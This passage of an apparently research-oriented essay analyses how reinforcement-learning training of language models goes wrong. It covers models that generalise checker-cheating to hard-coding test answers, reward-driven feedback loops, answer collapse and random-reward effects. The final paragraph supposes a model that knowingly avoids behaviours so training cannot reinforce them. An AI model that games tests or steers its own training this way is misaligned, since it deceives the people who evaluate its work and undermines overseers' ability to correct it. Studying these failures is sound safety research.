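Such habits can spread beyond the original task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on number puzzles where they could cheat by overriding the checker, then tested them on ordinary programming problems. There the models cheated in a new way, by writing the expected answers to the visible tests directly into their code. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's cheating rate on these problems rose from 4% before training to 41% after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 3% after supervised fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning.

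A model's behaviour in one training stage can also shape its training in the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the growing use of goblin metaphors by the company's models to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those mentioning goblins. During training, however, the use of these metaphors grew by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions as in responses with them.

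OpenAI also found many examples with these words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and describes a loop in which rewarded responses become training examples that strengthen the habit. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. This suggests that such a loop may have occurred, but GPT-5.5 began training before anyone had found the cause, and OpenAI reports no experiment that separates the effect of reused data from that of the reward.

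A model affects its own training most directly when its answers define the reward. In self-consistency training, the program samples several answers to a question and rewards those that agree with the others. If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, training pushes it towards always giving that answer. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that in its mathematical model, training has as many stable end points as there are possible answers, and nearly every run ends at one of them. A strong enough pull towards equal probabilities prevents this, but in the case the paper analyses, it also makes every answer equally likely.

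### Whether the reward is to blame

A sceptic can reply that none of these loops is evidence of a demon in the optimiser. On this view, training optimised for the reward the designers specified, and they should fix the reward or the data. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar take this position on lost diversity, which they blame on an objective that never rewards diversity.

One way to test the reply is to imagine an ideal optimiser that knows the average reward of every possible policy and picks the best one. If it would produce the same behaviour, the reward is at fault. The reward is at fault in both reward hacking and the goblins, since an ideal optimiser would exploit a broken checker more thoroughly than GRPO does. Neither meets the fourth condition for a demon, because the habit increases the reward that training optimises.

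The reply is weaker for lost diversity. An ideal optimiser would favour neither of two correct answers, so the update rule, not the reward, explains why one of them takes over. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's own analysis, three training methods use the same information about which answers are correct but have different outcomes. STaR, which trains a model on its own correct answers, lets one answer take over. GRPO leaves the shares to drift, and DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, makes the shares more equal. The designers could add a reward for diversity, as Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar propose, but that doesn't mean the original reward caused the problem.

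Random rewards separate the two explanations more clearly, because they contain no information about which answers are good. Chen and colleagues gave each response a reward of 0 or 1 by coin toss. A standard approximation predicts that entropy should then stay constant. Entropy fell instead, and they traced this loss of diversity to a rule in the optimiser that limits how much one update can change a token's probability.

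Chance alone can also change a model a lot. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took a partly trained language model and trained it on arithmetic with random rewards in 16 runs. Accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points on average, but in the best run it rose from 13.5% to 80%. The training responses came from an earlier version of the model and stayed fixed, so no data loop amplified the effect. A large change during reinforcement learning is therefore not enough to show that a loop exists.

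Some researchers dispute what such gains mean. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a case in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. One explanation is that the model had already seen much of the test.

The reply fails for Chung and colleagues' two options, where the reward is correct and constant and an ideal optimiser would always choose the option with a reward of 1. The worse option meets all four conditions for a demon: it wins by making itself more likely, competes with the better option, exploits the program's reliance on its own samples, and leaves the average reward at 0 instead of 1. But it is a very simple demon, created by a badly chosen baseline, and it doesn't develop better ways of steering the search.

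A model that understood its training could deliberately exploit the same weakness by never trying the behaviour that training would otherwise reinforce. Lochab and colleagues' training runs used 512 responses per step, so a behaviour with a probability of one in a million would appear about once every 2,000 steps. In between, no gradient would strengthen it, however high its reward. Such a model wouldn't have to shield any parameters from correction, but it would need to know which behaviours to avoid, and even people are still poor at predicting how a given selection of data will change a model. The operators can also add examples that the model would never produce. Chung and colleagues proved that, in their simple setting, trying every option often enough is sufficient to reach the best one.
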